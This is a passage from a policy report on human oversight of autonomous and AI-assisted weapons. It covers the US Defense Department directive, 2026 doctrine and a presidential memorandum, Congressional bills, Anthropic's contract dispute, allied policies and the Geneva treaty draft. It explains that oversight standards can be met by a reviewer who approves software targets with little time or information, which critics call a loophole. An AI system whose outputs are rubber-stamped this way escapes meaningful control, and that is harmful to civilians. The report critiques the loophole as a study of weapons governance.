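### What the American directive permits

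The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). An official described this version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Its main rule requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

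The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. American policy allows weapons to select targets, including people, without human approval because commanders can exercise their judgment before launch.

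The Pentagon controls these weapons mainly through a review by senior officials. Three officials, including the policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision and attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. A lethal weapon that selects people by itself needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it because of "urgent military need". The Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver.

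Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. If software finds a dozen armed men and an operator approves them as the target, the weapon used to kill them does not need that review, however little the operator knows about them.

The directive requires the armed services to train and certify operators, and it requires operators and commanders to understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Officials must also review an approved weapon again if its intended targets or surroundings change substantially, which might stop a force from moving a weapon from an empty front to a town without further testing. But neither the directive's statement of policy nor its list of officials' duties requires an operator to know who lives in the area where a weapon is used.

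Some developers have been slow to adopt the Pentagon's guidance on AI. Congress's audit office surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets, about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage, so the answers do not show how common these gaps are.

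### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI initiating actions under human monitoring, but it also includes cautions, reproduced by NDTV, that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

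The doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate intelligence by comparing target data from several platforms. This would work only if the sources were independent. Comparing copies of the outdated Minab record, for example, would have revealed no discrepancy.

The Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The first assurance does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. But the assurances came in a press statement, which lacks the force of a rule, and the Pentagon can decide which decisions are critical. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can already fire without an order, though officials may not count its software as AI.

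President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce it and required a review every year afterward. The memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while keeping systems reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do both, so the definition does not require anyone to approve each attack.

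The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Civilians abroad appear only in its opening, which states that AI can enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no public report seems to have appeared that the Pentagon had issued the new directive. It may have issued the directive quietly, as it did with the doctrine. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, but does not require it to tell the public. Work on the new drone headquarters has continued. Vincent reported that a memo of 30 November gave officials until 4 December to direct the armed services on careers in robotics. The Pentagon may therefore be deciding who will operate the weapons before the public has seen the new rules.

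A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. He asked what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He warned that an accident could lead a host government to close its bases or airspace to the United States, and that an adversary might trick a weapon into causing an accident to bring this about. Gallego treated legitimacy as a military asset, but by legitimacy he mainly meant acceptance by allied governments. He asked whether those governments had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, but telling them would not give the villagers living there a say.

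### Limits proposed by Congress and by a company

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning some of this policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text that the committee approved in June as part of the annual defence bill. It would keep the standard of appropriate human judgment and also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

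These rules would in effect require at least a person on the loop. A drone with no link to anyone, like those in Kokhanovskyi's "Terminator mode", would apparently break them. A drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot might also break them if courts or officials read the rules strictly.

The bill would also require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of target, and would create a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. These records could provide the error rates that are missing for the war in Ukraine. They might also show how little evidence an operator had when approving a target, but the provisions Liang describes would not require the operator to have more.

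The House version leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version. As of 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and the process will start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, whose proposal the Senate text largely follows, is in line to chair the committee.

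Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its Claude model by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

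The dispute went to court after the government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, reports that a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. By late September an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026). Trump's June memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

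The two sides were arguing about who makes the final decision. An officer who approved a target after 20 seconds, knowing nothing about it, would have met Amodei's stated condition that a human decide.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's rules use similar language. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove's comparison of the published policies of Australia's allies, which cites a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. A broader British policy commits Britain to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove treated both as current in 2026. "Context-appropriate" allows much the same flexibility as the American standard, although "meaningful human control" sounds stricter, and a person can oversee a weapon without approving its attacks. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and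 care" and clear human responsibility.

Australia has not published an operational standard. Its defence policy on AI, issued in March 2026, requires systems to be lawful, consistent with stated values and subject to proportionate controls. It does not specify what an officer must do when software recommends a target.

The Cove illustrates the problem with a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 a.m. It comes from software that an ally supplied, which reports a confidence of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met compiled the target's pattern of life over 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, of which the legal officer may use 30. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a procedure and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks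 about it for the next six months.

The confidence score means little unless the ally tested the software in a district where civilians carry rifles about as often.

To fill the gap, The Cove suggests that units try their own procedures. Staff could read aloud the software's confidence and the source of its data, flag data of doubtful origin, or require a second officer's approval for riskier strikes. A second officer may add little, given how readily skilled participants deferred to a human analyst in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. A better check is for the legal officer to ask whether the available evidence would identify the target as lawful without the AI. An honest answer would expose an approval based only on the software's output. The legal officer would also ask what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. That might prompt someone to ask about local customs, but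 none of the suggested procedures requires it.

### What the Geneva draft means by control

The United Nations talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducts the talks, contains wording the group had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025, on the understanding that no part was final until all of it was agreed.

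Under the draft, autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that they comply with international law. The phrase combines "judgement", the term in American policy, with "control", the term treaty supporters prefer. "Context-appropriate" means the amount and timing of human involvement can vary. A weapon defending a ship at sea might need less involvement than one searching a town.

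The draft lists measures states should take to ensure this control. People in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations and be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. To that end, they should limit the kinds of target it can attack, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself. People can do most of this before launch, so the draft does not require them to approve each attack. This is close to Deveraux's proposal for the US Army.

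The recommended measures also include restricting these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on fighters, because people are not objects. But nine months later, treaty supporters were still asking for a prohibition on targeting people.

Under the draft's two provisions on bias, states should do as much as possible to prevent and reduce automation bias and unintended bias, including bias in data sets. A set of images that showed rifles only in the hands of fighters would be biased, for example. The draft does not explain how a state should reduce either kind of bias or how much bias would be too much.

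The draft also requires people to understand the weapon. States should test it realistically to establish what it can do and its likely effects in different circumstances, and should train the people responsible for it. As in the American directive, the training covers the weapon's capabilities and limitations, not the people it will observe.

These provisions could still require local knowledge indirectly. The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. A force that did not know how many of a district's civilians carry rifles could hardly anticipate whom the weapon would kill. One state could therefore argue that the draft obliges it to find out, but another could reply that a general estimate is enough.

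The experts revised the text in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, urged governments to adopt the new draft or a stronger one. She wanted them to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that no state could claim that software was exercising the control. She also wanted the final instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to refer to human rights law, but said these changes could wait for negotiations.

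### Two more years of talks

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members ended a review conference by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument, instead of beginning the negotiations Docherty wanted. According to Anews, the experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

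Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations immediately. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that they wanted rules to prevent or limit machines that kill without human control or accountability. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Campaigners share this worry and fear that the weapons will soon be too common to regulate easily.

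The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. With a ban on targeting people, a machine would not have to distinguish a council of elders from a war party. The ban would not fully protect the elders, because a weapon allowed to attack vehicles might still hit their pickup trucks.

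The United States opposes a ban partly because it expects the weapons to spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 American paper arguing that automated identification and targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. This argument is much stronger when the targets are tanks and missiles than when they are people. Senior officials have also said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

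Russia's diplomats have argued in earlier talks that the existing law of war is sufficient. Campaigners accuse Russia of having been the main obstacle for many years. CNA reports that both Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, although it quotes neither government saying so.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October, 163 states called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it.

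### One remote reviewer under each text

Suppose software identifies the dozen men on the dirt road as fighters. A reviewer in Nevada who has never heard of a *jirga* has 20 seconds and a silent video, and approves the attack. The table applies each standard to this reviewer. "Meaningful human control" is listed separately because 42 states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025, although they have not agreed on a single definition.

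| Standard | Must a person approve each attack? | Would this reviewer satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive of 2023 | No | Probably, if trained on the system. There is no minimum time for a decision |
| US doctrine of April 2026 | Approval is current practice, but monitoring may replace it | Yes as a human in the loop, though this may be the over-reliance it warns against |
| US Senate bill | No, but an operator must be able to supervise and intervene | Probably |
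| British "appropriate human oversight" | Not expressly | Unclear, because it depends on what is appropriate |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | No | The draft would probably not apply |
| "Meaningful human control" | Versions differ | Probably not, for lack of time and information |
| Additional Protocol I | No | Only if no better check was feasible |

The Geneva draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so it would probably not apply when a reviewer approves the target. That approval is an intervention even if the reviewer checks almost nothing. The draft would not cover the software that recommended targets in Gaza and Iran, since people approved the strikes. The treaty that the Red Cross wants would have the same gap if it used a similar definition.

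If a different weapon selected its own targets while a supervisor from the district watched for hours, ready to stop it, the Pentagon's senior officials would have to review that weapon, and the Geneva rules would apply to it. Neither would happen if the uninformed reviewer in Nevada approved the target, although the supervisor would be much more likely to recognise a council. A state could therefore avoid the stricter rules by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

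The law of war applies in both cases, and its duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may require more of the reviewer than any rule about keeping a human in the loop. Twenty seconds of silent video would not be enough if the men were likely to stay for an hour and the force could reach somebody in the district by radio, but it might be if they were about to open fire on a patrol. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but this protects the men only if the reviewer has doubts, and someone who has never heard of a *jirga* may see no reason for any.
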